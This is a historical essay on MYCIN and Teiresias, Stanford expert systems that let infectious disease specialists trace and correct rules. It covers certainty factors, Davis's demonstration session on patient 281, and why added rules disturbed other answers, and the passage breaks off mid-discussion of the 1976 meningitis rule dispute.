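# Early expert systems that let users correct their rules, and why they had limited success

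## Rule-based expert systems and the plan to let experts correct them

An expert system is a computer program that solves problems in a narrow field using knowledge from human specialists. Researchers in artificial intelligence built many of them in the 1970s and 1980s, and a common design stored the knowledge as if-then rules that a specialist could read with a little help. This raised the hope that specialists could also correct the rules. When a program gave a wrong answer, a doctor, for example, might find the faulty rule and fix it without a programmer's help.

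The best-known attempt to let experts correct a rule-based system is Teiresias, which Randall Davis wrote at Stanford University in the 1970s so that specialists in infectious disease could correct MYCIN, a medical program. Convince, which Jin Kim and Judea Pearl built in the 1980s, is also often mentioned, but it used a network of probabilities instead of a list of rules. Almost everything in Teiresias depends on how MYCIN stored and used its rules.

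### How MYCIN reached a conclusion

MYCIN advised physicians on antibiotics. Work on it began at Stanford in the early 1970s. *Production Rules as a Representation for a Knowledge-Based Consultation Program* (Davis, Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1975) describes its task as choosing drugs for bacteremia, a bacterial infection of the blood; meningitis was added later. A physician at a terminal answered around fifty typed questions about the patient, and the program then printed the likely organisms and a recommended drug with its dose.

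The design has two main parts. The knowledge base holds the rules and facts about infectious disease. The inference engine applies them to the patient and ideally contains no medical knowledge. The Stanford group had learned the value of this split on an earlier chemistry program, DENDRAL. Buchanan and Shortliffe (1984), in *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter of their book on the MYCIN project, recall that DENDRAL's first version stored the atomic weight of carbon in a function that returned 12 when given the letter C. Whenever a new case involved an element the function didn't cover, somebody had to rewrite the function. After the group moved such facts from the code into simple lists, adding an element was easy.

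MYCIN's rules applied the same idea to medical judgment. Under Rule 36, paraphrased here, if an organism is gram-negative (the result of a laboratory stain that sorts bacteria into two large groups), rod-shaped, and anaerobic (it grows without oxygen), then there is suggestive evidence, of strength 0.6, that it is *Bacteroides*. The rule is stored as code in the programming language LISP, and the program automatically generates an English version from it. MYCIN had 200 rules in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978.

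The engine uses the rules backwards. It starts from the question it has to answer, looks for rules whose conclusions bear on that question, and then tries to establish their conditions, which raises new questions, and so on down until it reaches something only the physician can supply. This is backward chaining. Shortliffe, in *Details of the Consultation System*, walks through a chain of three rules that opens every consultation (the real rules have a few more conditions than I-need-this-so-I-need-that suggests):

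- Rule 92 is the top-level goal. If some organism in this patient requires therapy, compile a list of drugs that might work and choose the best. So the engine needs to establish whether any organism requires therapy.
- Rule 90 bears on that. An organism requires therapy if it is the cause of significant disease. So the engine needs to establish significance.
- Rule 38 bears on significance. An organism from a normally sterile site in the body is probably significant. So the engine needs the site of the culture.

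MYCIN has no rules for inferring where a sample came from, so it prompts the physician for the site. If the physician enters blood, which is normally sterile, MYCIN infers that the organism is probably significant and therefore requires therapy. It can then choose drugs.

Correcting MYCIN is easier because nobody has to link its rules together by hand. For each clinical fact, the program keeps a list of the rules that can conclude something about it, and it adds each new rule to the appropriate list. The engine then finds the rule whenever that fact is in question, so whoever writes the rule doesn't have to specify where in the chain it belongs. In *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, van Melle went further and held that people could add, delete or modify single rules without drastically affecting the system's overall performance, though this leaves room for smaller effects.

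The chain of rules also serves as an explanation. Instead of answering a question, a physician can type WHY, and MYCIN displays the rule it is trying to apply. In van Melle's example, the program has asked whether the laboratory added penicillinase, an enzyme that destroys penicillin, to a blood culture. The first WHY brings up a rule for deciding whether the organism is a contaminant. The second brings up the rule that uses that conclusion to decide whether there is significant disease, and the third leads to Rule 90 and the need for therapy. A specialist who disagrees with MYCIN can therefore follow the chain upward and look for the rule that is wrong.

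### Certainty factors

The 0.6 in Rule 36 is a certainty factor, a number from -1 to +1 that marks how strongly the evidence supports or opposes a conclusion. At +1 the conclusion is certain, and at -1 the evidence has ruled it out. Zero means either that there is no evidence or that the evidence balances. DENDRAL had no such numbers, but *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, another chapter of the 1984 book, reports that the physicians who supplied MYCIN's first rules, Stanley Cohen and Stanton Axline, kept describing findings that "suggest" a conclusion or lend it credence.

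When a rule applies, MYCIN takes the certainty of its weakest condition and multiplies it by the rule's own factor. Shortliffe's example has an organism that is gram-negative with certainty 1.0, a rod with 0.8 and aerobic with 0.6. The weakest is 0.6, the rule's factor is 0.8, and the conclusion therefore gets 0.48. (A condition at 0.2 or below counts as failed, and the engine drops the rule.)

Often several rules point to the same conclusion. If one positive result contributes x and another contributes y, MYCIN combines them as

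x + y(1 - x).

With x = 0.6 and y = 0.4, that gives 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.76. The second piece of evidence closes 40 percent of the gap between 0.6 and certainty. The order of the evidence doesn't affect the total, which can't exceed 1.

Conflicting evidence caused more trouble. The original MYCIN kept one total for the evidence supporting a hypothesis and another for the evidence against it, then subtracted the second from the first. Eight or nine supporting rules could easily bring the first total to 0.999. A single opposing rule of strength 0.8 would then reduce the result to 0.199, just below the 0.2 cutoff, and MYCIN would treat a very well supported hypothesis as if it had no support. This occasionally produced wrong conclusions in practice. Van Melle's replacement formula, which came into use around 1977, adds the two signed numbers and divides the sum by 1 minus the smaller of their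 magnitudes. With this formula, the same evidence gives a result above 0.99.

That fault was in the engine's arithmetic, so the answer could be wrong even if each of the nine or ten rules was medically right. A specialist who used WHY to trace the reasoning up the chain of rules would have found no bad rule to correct.

The numbers had other weaknesses. Heckerman and Shortliffe later argued in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks* that belief networks overcome many of them. These networks, the kind of representation Convince used, are graphs of variables whose links carry conditional probabilities. But in the 1970s the Stanford group mostly kept the scheme unchanged, because MYCIN's decisions were good and a single number per rule was easier to get from a busy physician than two or three.

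### The knowledge engineer and the six-step cycle

A knowledge engineer had to translate the physicians' knowledge into LISP. The engineer interviews the domain expert (the specialist whose knowledge the system is to hold) and turns the answers into rules the program can use. This is awkward because the engineer understands far less of the field than the expert does, and Buchanan and Shortliffe point out that the vocabulary an expert uses with a novice is probably too crude for solving hard cases. The two therefore have to agree on the basic concepts first. After that, they add rules quickly, then spend a long time testing and refining them.

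Buchanan and Shortliffe set out that later work as a cycle:

1. The expert tells the knowledge engineer which rules to add or change.
2. The engineer makes the changes.
3. The engineer runs one or more old cases to check that their answers still hold.
4. If an old case has gone wrong, the engineer discusses it with the expert and they return to step 1.
5. The expert tries the modified system on new cases until a problem turns up.
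6. If a substantial number of new cases pass without a problem, they stop. Otherwise they return to step 1.

This procedure is sound, and its proponents thought it simple and effective, but it is slow. If the expert notices one missing condition in one rule, the expert has to explain it to the engineer, who has to put it into the program's terms and rerun the old cases. If any of those now comes out differently, the two have to meet again before trying a new case. They have to repeat this process for the next missing condition. Davis (1979), in *Interactive Transfer of Expertise*, wrote that assembling a knowledge base by hand might take several person-years, and Buchanan and Shortliffe counted the slowness of this loop among the key problems in building an expert system.

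Ordinary engineering reduced some of the delay. The group built a library of old cases that the computer could run overnight, recording every piece of advice that had changed. By 1974 it also had a simple way to enter rules in something like English. The user typed a rule for *Bacteroides* line by line and gave it a certainty of 9 on a scale of 1 to 10. MYCIN correctly split "gram negative rod" into a condition on the stain and a condition on the shape, then printed its interpretation of the rule for approval. But this tool was for Shortliffe, who was acting as the knowledge engineer, and nobody tried to get the physicians to use it.

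The next step was to let the expert change the program without going through the engineer. Davis designed Teiresias to give the expert much the same help that a programmer would give. It was meant for steps 1, 2 and 5 of the cycle, which were stating the change, making it, and trying the program on new cases to find the next fault. The project had this goal from the start. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* reproduces part of the group's first grant application, from October 1973, whose third aim was to let experts in infectious disease teach MYCIN their own decision rules.

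Even a perfect tool for editing rules would have saved only part of the working time. Much of that time, especially in the early years, went on work outside the cycle, either rewriting the program to handle a new kind of knowledge the experts had brought up or rethinking how it approached the whole problem.

### McCarthy's Advice Taker

The idea of improving a program by telling it things predates MYCIN. John McCarthy presented it at a conference in Teddington, England, in late 1958. In *Programs with Common Sense*, McCarthy (1960) proposed the Advice Taker, a program whose behavior would be "improvable merely by making statements to it". The person making the statements would need little or no knowledge of the program or of what it already contained.

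His argument turned on the difference between orders and statements of fact. People program a computer mainly with orders, which have to come in the right sequence and assume a particular starting state. People instruct one another mainly with statements. The meaning of a statement depends much less on order, so afterthoughts are easy to add, and its effect depends less on what the listener already believes, so the instructor needs to know less about that. (MYCIN's designers were after the same thing when they left their rules unlinked.)

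McCarthy's example was a trip to the airport. The program would have premises such as "I am at my desk", "the desk is at home" and "the car is at home", and general rules about walking and driving. From these it would deduce a plan to walk to the car and drive to the airport. One general premise was that "at" is transitive, so if x is at y and y is at z, then x is at z.

The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel objected to that premise in the discussion afterwards. If "at" can mean "in the immediate neighborhood of", as it seems to in "I am at my desk", then transitivity implies that everything is in the immediate neighborhood of everything else. This is a good objection, and it applies beyond the airport example. The premise looks harmless to the person who states it and works in the case at hand, but it leads to false conclusions when combined with other statements that person wasn't thinking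 about. McCarthy's main hope was that the instructor wouldn't need to think about those other statements.

McCarthy had not yet started to program the Advice Taker when he proposed it in the paper. When Buchanan and Shortliffe invoked it a quarter of a century later, they claimed only that letting an expert sometimes use the Stanford tools without an engineer was "approaching" McCarthy's idea.

Davis, too, asked more of the instructor than McCarthy had. The expert using Teiresias would not need to know LISP, but would need to understand what a rule is, what a certainty factor is and, in outline, how backward chaining works. Davis held that one example rule and a brief explanation were enough for MYCIN. He called it a nontrivial assumption that a program with a different control structure could be explained as clearly. He also assumed that the inference engine was already sound, so that any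 error would be in the knowledge base, but the error in the arithmetic that van Melle had to replace was outside it.

### What "users" meant, and a verdict from 2022

Infectious disease specialists were the ones meant to correct MYCIN's rules. A specialist would run the program on a difficult case specifically to find its mistakes. An ordinary user was a physician who wanted advice about a sick patient, and who could answer questions and type WHY but had no part in changing the rules. Because the word "user" covers both groups, later accounts can easily give the impression that Stanford had planned to let anyone at a terminal change the rules.

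In its survey of earlier work, *Towards Teachable Reasoning Systems* (Dalvi Mishra, Tafjord and Clark, 2022) reports in a single sentence that early attempts at having users debug rule-based representations "had limited success", with Teiresias and Convince as examples. It gives no reasons for this verdict, and it groups Convince with the rule-based systems, although Convince used a belief network. The paper's own system is a question-answering program built on a language model, and people can correct it in plain English. The paper describes this system as a modern formulation of the same goal.

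But Buchanan and Shortliffe, two of the people closest to Teiresias, considered the experiment "highly successful", while conceding in the same sentence that their infectious disease specialists never routinely used the complete program. I don't think these judgments conflict.

 

A program can succeed technically and still attract few users. Correcting an expert system involves several tasks that can succeed or fail separately: finding the fault, stating a repair, predicting how the repair will affect other answers, and persuading a busy specialist to do any of this.

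## How Teiresias led an expert from a wrong diagnosis to a new rule

Davis demonstrated Teiresias on a single case, patient 281 in MYCIN's library, and published the full session. The session has five phases: finding the fault, interpreting the rule that the expert types, correcting that interpretation, comparing the rule with others on the same topic, and rerunning the case.

The patient, a 34-year-old man entered as Albert Hall, had bacteria in his blood. *Explanation* (1980), a draft chapter of Davis's book on Teiresias, prints all 27 questions that MYCIN asked about him. Four of the answers matter later: the organism was a gram-negative rod, it grew both with and without oxygen (which makes it "facultative"), he didn't catch the infection in hospital, and the organism probably entered his blood through the gastrointestinal tract. MYCIN named two likely organisms, *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas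 aeruginosa*.

The expert found three errors in MYCIN's list. *Pseudomonas* didn't belong on it, and *Klebsiella pneumoniae* and a type of *Proteus* were missing. The expert signed in as "Dr. Davis", which suggests that the person at the terminal was Davis, who wrote Teiresias, and not a specialist in infectious disease. The rerun is dated December 18, 1975, but the draft chapter's copy of the same consultation has a 1976 header and a patient who fell ill in December 1977. Davis probably pieced the printed session together from more than one run.

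### Searching alone with WHY and HOW

Teiresias offered the expert three options: search for the fault alone, accept guidance, or leave the problem for another day. (The last option sent a note with the case number to a file that the programmers read.)

An expert who searches for the fault alone uses WHY and a second command, HOW. Both rely on a tree that records every rule MYCIN has tried, with the main question at the top. WHY moves up the tree, and HOW moves down from a conclusion or goal to the rules that could establish it. During an ordinary consultation, HOW lists rules that MYCIN has used, is using or will try later. When an expert is looking for a fault, it also lists the rules that failed.

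The draft chapter shows this kind of search on patient 281. Teiresias starts the expert at the rule that produced *Pseudomonas*, Rule 184, paraphrased here:

> If the category of the organism is not known, and the organism is a gram-negative, facultative rod, then there is weak evidence (0.3) that it is *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*.

"Category" here means a broad group of bacteria, such as a family. The expert types HOW for the first condition and learns that MYCIN tried Rule 50 and Rule 116 to find the category, and that both failed. A second HOW shows that Rule 50 would have put the organism in the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes many gut bacteria, with a certainty of 0.7, but only if the patient had caught the infection in hospital. A third HOW shows that Rule 116 is for meningitis in babies up to two months old. Neither rule fits a 34-year-old who fell ill outside hospital. The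 expert types OK and chooses to enter a new rule.

Some chains are much longer than this one, and some of their steps are trivial. One of MYCIN's rules concludes that an organism that is gram-positive and a rod belongs to the category of gram-positive rods. Davis therefore let the user put a number after WHY, mainly to control the amount of detail. WHY 4 covers four tenths of the distance to the top of the tree in one answer. Each rule adds a distance of -log(CF), where CF is the rule's certainty factor. A rule with a factor of 1, such as a definition, adds nothing. Davis admitted that the formula had no formal justification and took no account of what the user already knew.

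These commands let a person debug the reasoning without seeing any code, but they could only replay what MYCIN did with its rules. The final choice of drugs was made largely by complicated LISP code rather than rules, and it had to cover the likely organisms with few drugs and few side effects. A physician who accepted the diagnosis but disliked the prescription could not have used HOW to trace that part of the program.

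### The guided search

An expert who accepts guidance only has to answer questions. Davis derived the questions from an analysis of MYCIN's engine, which *Knowledge Acquisition I* (1980), another chapter of the draft, sets out. If MYCIN has a wrong value for some fact, then a rule that applied has an error in its conclusion, or a rule applied when it shouldn't have, or a rule failed when it should have applied, or a rule is missing. Teiresias works through these possibilities roughly as follows:

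1. Take one wrong answer at a time, starting with an answer that shouldn't have appeared, if there is one. (If the only problem is a missing answer, go to step 5.)
2. Show the rules that produced the answer and ask whether they are correct. If one isn't, open it in the rule editor.
3. If they are correct, ask whether any of them should have failed in this case. If none should have, ask for a new rule that argues against the answer.
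4. If one should have failed, ask which of its conditions should have been false. If MYCIN had a wrong value for that condition, return to step 2 with that value. If it had no value, ask what the value should have been.
5. Show the rules that could have concluded the right value, and mark the condition on which each one failed. If a rule is incorrect, open it in the editor. If a rule should have applied, repeat the search on the condition that failed.
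6. If the rules are all correct and none should have applied, ask whether a rule is missing. If so, ask for it. If not, log the case for the programmers and stop.

Step 1 begins with unwanted answers because Davis had found that the fault behind one often causes other errors too.

For patient 281, the expert approves Rule 184 but replies that its first condition should have been false, since MYCIN should have been able to work out the category. When Teiresias prompts for the category, the expert types Enterobacteriaceae. Teiresias then displays Rules 50 and 116 with their failed conditions marked. The list is short because knowing the right category rules out rules about other categories. The expert approves both rules, confirms that neither should have applied, and agrees that a rule is missing.

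After eight short answers, a complaint about a diagnosis has become a request for one rule. The rule must apply to this patient and conclude that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae. Davis thought this was much easier than asking an expert what a program should know about patients in general. A specialist may never have put the relevant knowledge into words, and a specific mistake shows which piece is needed.

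The procedure was rigid, though. The expert usually couldn't take back an answer. The search also began only when the diagnosis was wrong, so two errors that canceled each other out would go unnoticed unless the expert had interrupted the consultation earlier.

### Deciding which rule to blame

Finding the chain of rules behind an error is easier than deciding which part of the chain is at fault. Machine learning researchers call this decision credit assignment. Even in this small example, the expert could have removed *Pseudomonas* from the diagnosis by deleting Rule 184, by writing a rule that argues against *Pseudomonas*, by extending Rule 50 to infections caught outside hospital, or by adding a new rule about the category. All four repairs are consistent with MYCIN's record of which rules applied and which failed.

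Teiresias left the decision to the expert because its only source of medical knowledge was the knowledge base, which might itself be wrong. Davis placed the program between ordinary debuggers, which wait for commands, and debuggers like the one Brown and Burton described in 1978, which have knowledge of the subject and can locate a fault themselves. A program could instead derive rules from a large set of examples without questioning an expert, but many fields didn't yet have such data. With only one patient's case and one expert to work from, Teiresias could ask precise questions but couldn't check the answers.

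The expert needs more than medical knowledge to give those replies. The first condition of Rule 184, that the category is not known, describes the state of MYCIN's reasoning, not Albert Hall. To call the rule correct, the expert has to understand that it is a fallback for when MYCIN has failed to work out the category. A physician who read it as a plain statement about bacteria could easily have changed the wrong rule.

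### Turning the expert's English into code

For the new rule, Rule 383, the expert typed two conditions, that the patient's infection is primary bacteremia (roughly, a bloodstream infection without an identified source elsewhere in the body) and that the site is one of the sterile sites. The conclusion was evidence, of strength 0.8, that the category is Enterobacteriaceae. Teiresias took 10 to 30 seconds of computer time to process this, then printed an interpretation with four conditions, none of which was what the expert meant.

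Davis had deliberately done without a grammatical parser. Experts wrote tersely and often ungrammatically, and most of their technical terms had only one meaning, so it seemed enough to look at individual words. For the line "the patient's infection is primary-bacteremia", the method works like this:

- Teiresias reduces each word to its root and drops words such as "the".
- It looks up what each remaining word could refer to in MYCIN's vocabulary. "Primary-bacteremia" can only be a value, but "infection" could point to any of five attributes. One is the type of infection, another is an infection that the therapy should also cover, and a third is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital.
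- The word "is" suggests a function called SAME, which has a template with blanks for an object, an attribute and a value.
- Teiresias fills in the value first, because values are usually unambiguous. Two attributes can take primary bacteremia as their value, the type of infection and the infection to be covered, so there are two candidate conditions.
- It then looks for further conditions in any words it hasn't yet used. Within one interpretation, each word may have only one meaning.

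Taken together, "infection" and "primary-bacteremia" give the condition the expert intended. But Teiresias interpreted them separately. From "primary-bacteremia" it produced the condition that the therapy should cover primary bacteremia, and from "infection" the condition that the patient caught the infection in hospital. It made the same kind of mistake in the next line, where it produced one condition from "sterile" and another from "sites".

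Teiresias chose among interpretations by combining two scores. The text score measured how strongly the words supported an interpretation. A condition scored highest if the line contained separate evidence for the attribute and the value, and lower if Teiresias had to infer the attribute from the value. The prediction score measured how well the interpretation matched what rules on the topic usually contained. This second score carried more weight, so the system tended, as Davis acknowledged, to "hear what it expects to hear".

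### How Teiresias built a rule model

The expectations came from rule models, summaries that Teiresias compiled automatically from the rules already in the knowledge base. Davis had noticed that rules on the same topic looked alike, and he checked this impression with three clinicians from the project. Each of them sorted 300 rules into groups, using any standard of similarity they liked. They arrived at the same groups, apart from some finer subdivisions, and disagreed substantially about only six rules. This is good evidence that the rules fall into natural groups, but not that conditions which often occur together within a group belong together medically.

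Teiresias arranged the models in trees. One tree started with a model of all rules about an organism's category. The next level had separate models for rules that assign a category and rules that exclude one, and the level below that had models for particular categories, where they existed. There was no model for the Enterobacteriaceae, so for Rule 383 Teiresias used the more general CATEGORY-IS model, which covered all rules that assign a category.

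That model summarizes six rules. Their certainty factors are 0.33 (Rule 116), 0.70 (Rule 50), 0.80 (Rule 37), 0.90 (Rule 95) and 1.0 (Rules 140 and 152). Teiresias records an attribute as typical if it appears in the conditions of at least 30 percent of the rules. It also records the functions, such as SAME, that account for at least 75 percent of the attribute's appearances. It records a correlation between two attributes if the second appears in at least 80 percent of the rules that contain the first. Davis chose these thresholds by trial and error so that the results would resemble the clinicians' groups.

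Each pattern has a strength, which is the sum of the certainty factors of the rules behind it. Davis doesn't list those rules for each pattern, but the six factors can produce each of the following sums in only one way:

| Pattern in the conditions | Strength | Rules whose factors give this sum |
|---|---|---|
| Rules typically mention the gram stain and the organism's shape | 3.83 | 37, 50, 116, 140, 152 |
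| Rules that mention whether the patient caught the infection in hospital also mention oxygen use, shape and stain | 1.50 | 37, 50 |
| Rules that mention the site of the culture also mention the type of infection and the portal of entry | 1.23 | 95, 116 |

Summing the factors gives more weight to common patterns and to more certain rules. Davis defended this as plausible but conceded that it was an example of what Patrick Winston, who had written a program that learned concepts from a teacher's examples, called the "fallacy that frequent appearance means importance". Teiresias couldn't distinguish meaningful correlations from accidental ones, which were likely with six rules in the model.

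The strengths of the patterns may explain why Teiresias misread the first line. Davis doesn't print the scores, but the pattern for catching an infection in hospital is stronger, at 1.50, than the one for the type of infection, at 1.23. If that difference decided the reading, the rule model led Teiresias toward a rule that couldn't have worked for Albert Hall, because the expert had already answered that he didn't catch his infection in hospital. Teiresias tested new rules against the facts of the case only after the expert had approved the wording.

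### Repairing the misreading

The expert didn't have to type the rule again, because Teiresias had kept the other interpretations. When the expert entered CHANGE 1, Teiresias looked for the smallest change that would give a different condition and offered the correct one, that the infection is primary bacteremia. It then proposed deleting condition 2, about the hospital, since "infection" couldn't have both meanings. The expert deleted condition 3 by mistake, restored it, deleted condition 4 and then corrected condition 3. Perhaps Davis made the mistake on purpose to show that a user could undo a deletion. Finally, Teiresias translated the LISP code back into English, and the expert approved it.

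This went smoothly because the expert knew what kinds of mistakes to expect. All four conditions were wrong, so asking Teiresias to change them all would have been natural. According to the draft chapter, a user needs some familiarity with the program to see that conditions 1 and 3 are near misses while 2 and 4 are leftovers. The brief introduction that Davis thought sufficient for experts wouldn't have covered these quirks of the language routines. Davis considered the weakness of those routines the largest barrier to better performance.

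### Second-guessing the expert

After the expert approved the rule, Teiresias compared it with the CATEGORY-IS model, a step Davis called second-guessing. The new rule mentioned the site of the culture and the type of infection but not the portal of entry, the route by which the organism entered the body. Teiresias printed a message that most rules about category that mention the site and the infection type also mention the portal, and offered to write the missing condition. The expert accepted, and Teiresias added the condition that the portal of entry is the gastrointestinal tract, a value it took from the answer to question 18.

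Because Teiresias took the value from the current case, the condition was certain to be true of that patient but not necessarily right in general. Davis noted that the correct condition might be broader. The claim about "most rules" was also weak, since the strength of 1.23 can only come from Rules 95 and 116, which is two rules at best. Rule 116, as printed in the session, has no condition about a portal of entry.

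Teiresias did not mention the strongest patterns in the model. Five of the six rules test the gram stain, but the new rule, Rule 383, tests neither the stain nor the shape. Davis designed second-guessing to respond when a new rule matched part of a correlation, for example by testing site and infection but not portal. The correlation between stain and shape has a strength of 3.83, but Rule 383 matched no part of it, so Teiresias did not suggest adding either one.

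Teiresias then suggested that the rule should also conclude something about the organism's identity, but the expert declined. In *Conclusions* (1980), the final chapter of the draft, Davis wonders whether second-guessing would help experts or just get in their way. In a footnote, he compares the program to an overeager student and regrets that there is no way to tell it to "keep quiet and listen".

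### The rerun

Before adding the rule, Teiresias checked that the rule could repair the fault. Its conclusion had to support Enterobacteriaceae as the category, not rule it out, and none of its conditions could be certain to fail for this patient. If the expert had accidentally typed that the site was not one of the sterile sites, Teiresias would have identified that condition as the problem and offered to reopen the editor.

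The expert then typed a reason for the rule, which Teiresias stored with the expert's name, the date and the patient's number. The rule went into a file of that expert's own changes, which Teiresias could restore at the next session. It would join the shared knowledge base only after the project's experts agreed to it. This let each expert keep personal preferences without changing the standard system for others.

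For the rerun, Teiresias kept only the expert's answers from the consultation and restarted MYCIN. This time MYCIN named *E. coli*, *Klebsiella pneumoniae* and the *Proteus*, as the expert wanted. Rule 383 had corrected all three errors by supplying a category. This made the first condition of Rule 184 false, so *Pseudomonas* disappeared. Rule 84, which needs a category, had failed the first time but now applied and added the two missing organisms.

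### A fault made to order

The session is a real trace of a working program, and it shows that the method can take someone from a wrong answer to a working rule without any programming. But Davis created the fault himself by deleting a rule and all references to it from the knowledge base. He picked that rule because replacing it would demonstrate many of the program's features in one example. The search was therefore bound to end at a single missing rule, the kind of fault Teiresias handled best.

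Davis doesn't name the deleted rule, but it may well have been Rule 37. As printed in the draft chapter on explanation, Rule 37 assigns an organism to the Enterobacteriaceae with a certainty of 0.8 if it is a gram-negative, facultative rod and the patient didn't catch the infection in hospital. Albert Hall's case meets all four conditions. The CATEGORY-IS model still lists Rule 37 as an example, but neither search for rules that could have supplied the category found it.

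If this is right, the expert corrected the diagnosis without restoring the missing knowledge. Rule 37 relies mainly on features of the organism, whereas Rule 383 relies on the type of infection, the site and the portal of entry. Both give the right category for Albert Hall. But the Enterobacteriaceae are gram-negative rods, and Rule 383 has no condition that excludes a gram-positive organism that reached the blood from the gut. Rerunning the same case couldn't reveal this, and Davis had only briefly considered how a new rule might affect the rest of the knowledge base.

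Davis thought adding rules one at a time was perhaps the most limiting part of the approach. It suits a nearly finished system, where an error may come from one or a few missing rules. (Teiresias could also handle less convenient cases than the one in the demonstration, including three separate faults in one consultation.) Early on, when whole areas of a subject are missing, an expert needs to enter groups of rules or describe larger parts of the task. Experts also tended to think of a series of decisions as a procedure and liked to draw it as a flowchart. A flowchart can always be converted into separate rules, but this sometimes means rethinking the knowledge itself. Davis wrote that systems should acquire knowledge day by day or instructor by instructor instead of rule by rule.

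Teiresias had one way to look for gaps beyond the current error. An expert could type "What would you like to know?", and the program would go through its rule models, starting with those based on the fewest rules. In the published example, it reports having only two rules for identifying enterococcus and two for infective endocarditis, an infection of the heart, and offers to accept another rule. But a small number of rules doesn't necessarily indicate a gap, since three or four may cover everything known about one subject while a hundred may not be enough for another. The list also left out every subject that had no rule model, which is where the largest gaps could be.

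Teiresias was also little help if the fault lay in the inference engine, which Davis assumed to be sound. If an expert rejected every explanation it offered, Teiresias would log the case for the programmers, but an expert might not get that far. For example, MYCIN's original arithmetic let one opposing rule of strength 0.8 outweigh many supporting ones. An expert who saw that the right organism was missing might reasonably have added another supporting rule, but that could never have worked, because the supporting total always stayed below 1 unless some rule was certain. The only change to the rules that would have worked was to weaken or remove the opposing one, even if it was medically correct. Because Teiresias searched only the knowledge base for faults, it could lead an expert to do this.

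The rule models carried a similar risk. They help only if the existing rules are correct and resemble later ones, and Davis warned that when either assumption fails the system may "continue stubbornly down the wrong path". The demonstration shows how this could happen. The expert hadn't thought of the portal condition in Rule 383. Teiresias had added it because of a pattern in the CATEGORY-IS model linking site, infection and portal. Teiresias recomputed the relevant models after every change, so Rule 383 would have become the model's seventh example, and its factor of 0.8 would have raised the pattern's strength from 1.23 to 2.03. Teiresias would then have counted a condition it had added because of the pattern as further evidence for the pattern.

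Davis saw the same loop mainly as an advantage, because models built from more rules should be more reliable. That holds if the new rules are independent of the models. As a remedy, Davis also suggested showing experts each new pattern and letting them reject the accidental ones. The original design had hidden the models to spare experts the trouble, so an expert might use Teiresias without knowing that the models existed.

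Even with better models, it was unclear how much of the human assistant's work a program could take over. New experts needed time to get used to how MYCIN divided up their field. Until then, the assistant often had to reinterpret their statements to fit, as well as translate them into LISP. An expert working directly with Teiresias would have to do this alone, perhaps without noticing that the program represented the subject differently than they did. Davis asked whether anyone could formalize the assistant's skill and build it into the system, and expected this to be difficult.

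## Why changing one rule disturbed others

MYCIN applies a new rule to every later patient who meets its conditions, not just to the one whose wrong diagnosis prompted it. So a correction aimed at one answer can change others. The Stanford group had hoped that these side effects would be rare enough for experts to ignore.

That hope rested on two assumptions, and *Knowledge Engineering* reports that the group had to qualify both. The group had assumed that the rules were independent enough for an expert to write a new one without looking at the others. But some experts did better when they saw similar rules first, mainly because they found it hard to choose a certainty factor in isolation. It was easier to place a finding between stronger and weaker evidence they had already rated. The group had also assumed that experts didn't need to learn how the engine used rules and combined their certainty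 factors, but an expert sometimes had to know this to predict how a new rule would affect the final answer.

### Three weak rules and a cutoff

MYCIN treats any conclusion with a certainty of 0.2 or less as not known. The reason for this cutoff was practical. A sick patient shows a little evidence for almost every disease, and without a cutoff the program would have asked about, and perhaps treated, nearly all of them. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the last chapter of the 1984 book on MYCIN, calls the value of 0.2 arbitrary. It adds that people sometimes chose certainty factors with the cutoff in mind, and gives the example of two rules for *Streptococcus*, each with a factor of 0.1. If both apply, MYCIN's formula for combining positive evidence gives

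0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.19,

and *Streptococcus* stays off the list of organisms to consider further. Now suppose a specialist adds a third rule of 0.1, and it applies to the same patient:

0.19 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.271.

*Streptococcus* is now on the list, and MYCIN may choose a different drug to cover it. The specialist may well have been right to rate the new finding as very weak evidence, but the rule's effect depends on how many other weak rules apply to the patient, which the specialist can't tell from the new rule alone. The rule can change the prescription if two others apply, but not if only one does.

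The change can also spread, because the conclusion of one rule is often a condition of another. Rule 184, which wrongly produced *Pseudomonas* for Albert Hall, applies only if the category of the organism is not known. Suppose two weak rules have given a patient's organism a category with a certainty of 0.19. The category still counts as unknown, so Rule 184 applies. If someone adds a third weak rule that supports the same category, the certainty rises to 0.271 and the category counts as known. Rule 184 then no longer applies, and its evidence for *Pseudomonas* disappears, although the person who wrote the new rule may not have been thinking about *Pseudomonas*.

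Above the cutoff, weak rules cause a problem that builds more slowly. Each one closes part of the remaining gap to 1, so enough of them will make almost any conclusion look certain. Ten rules of 0.1 combine to 0.65, and 44 combine to 0.99. Only 13 rules of 0.3 are needed to reach 0.99. *Major Lessons from This Work* warns that the scheme depends on relatively few rules applying at any point, because otherwise every hypothesis rises to 0.99 and the scores no longer separate strong support from weak. The group considered damping the formula but never did, since the problem didn't become serious in infectious disease. It is still a drawback in a program that people are supposed to improve by adding rules.

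Even the way an expert divides a statement into rules can change the result. Suppose any one of three findings is evidence of strength 0.5 for a disease. MYCIN didn't accept "or" as the main connective of a rule, so an expert would naturally write three rules, one for each finding. For a patient with all three findings, these rules together give 0.875. A single rule covering the three alternatives, which the LISP code allowed with a small trick, would give 0.5. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* acknowledges the discrepancy but says no clear need to fix it ever arose.

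### The dispute over the meningitis rules

In February 1976 the group argued about this by email, and the same chapter reprints the messages. A new set of meningitis rules by Victor Yu, a physician on the project, prompted the argument. Yu's rules drew on many small clinical signs, and he rated them in steps of 0.05, starting at 0.05. He had adjusted the numbers of various rules while working out a scale that suited the cutoff and the combining formula, but then he left the scale alone. If the program got a case wrong, he looked for missing medical information instead of changing the numbers until the answer came out right.

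William Clancey, then a student on the project, objected to certainty factors below 0.2. He had found that factors above 0.2 could vary by as much as 0.2 without affecting which rules applied, but that small differences below that cutoff did affect it. He also doubted that Yu or anyone else could weigh a minor fact independently of its context. Two facts might together suggest a fungus, while another two with the same numbers might make no medical sense together, and the formula would treat both pairs alike. Clancey suspected that many of Yu's rules were fragments of larger rules that somebody ought to write out in full.

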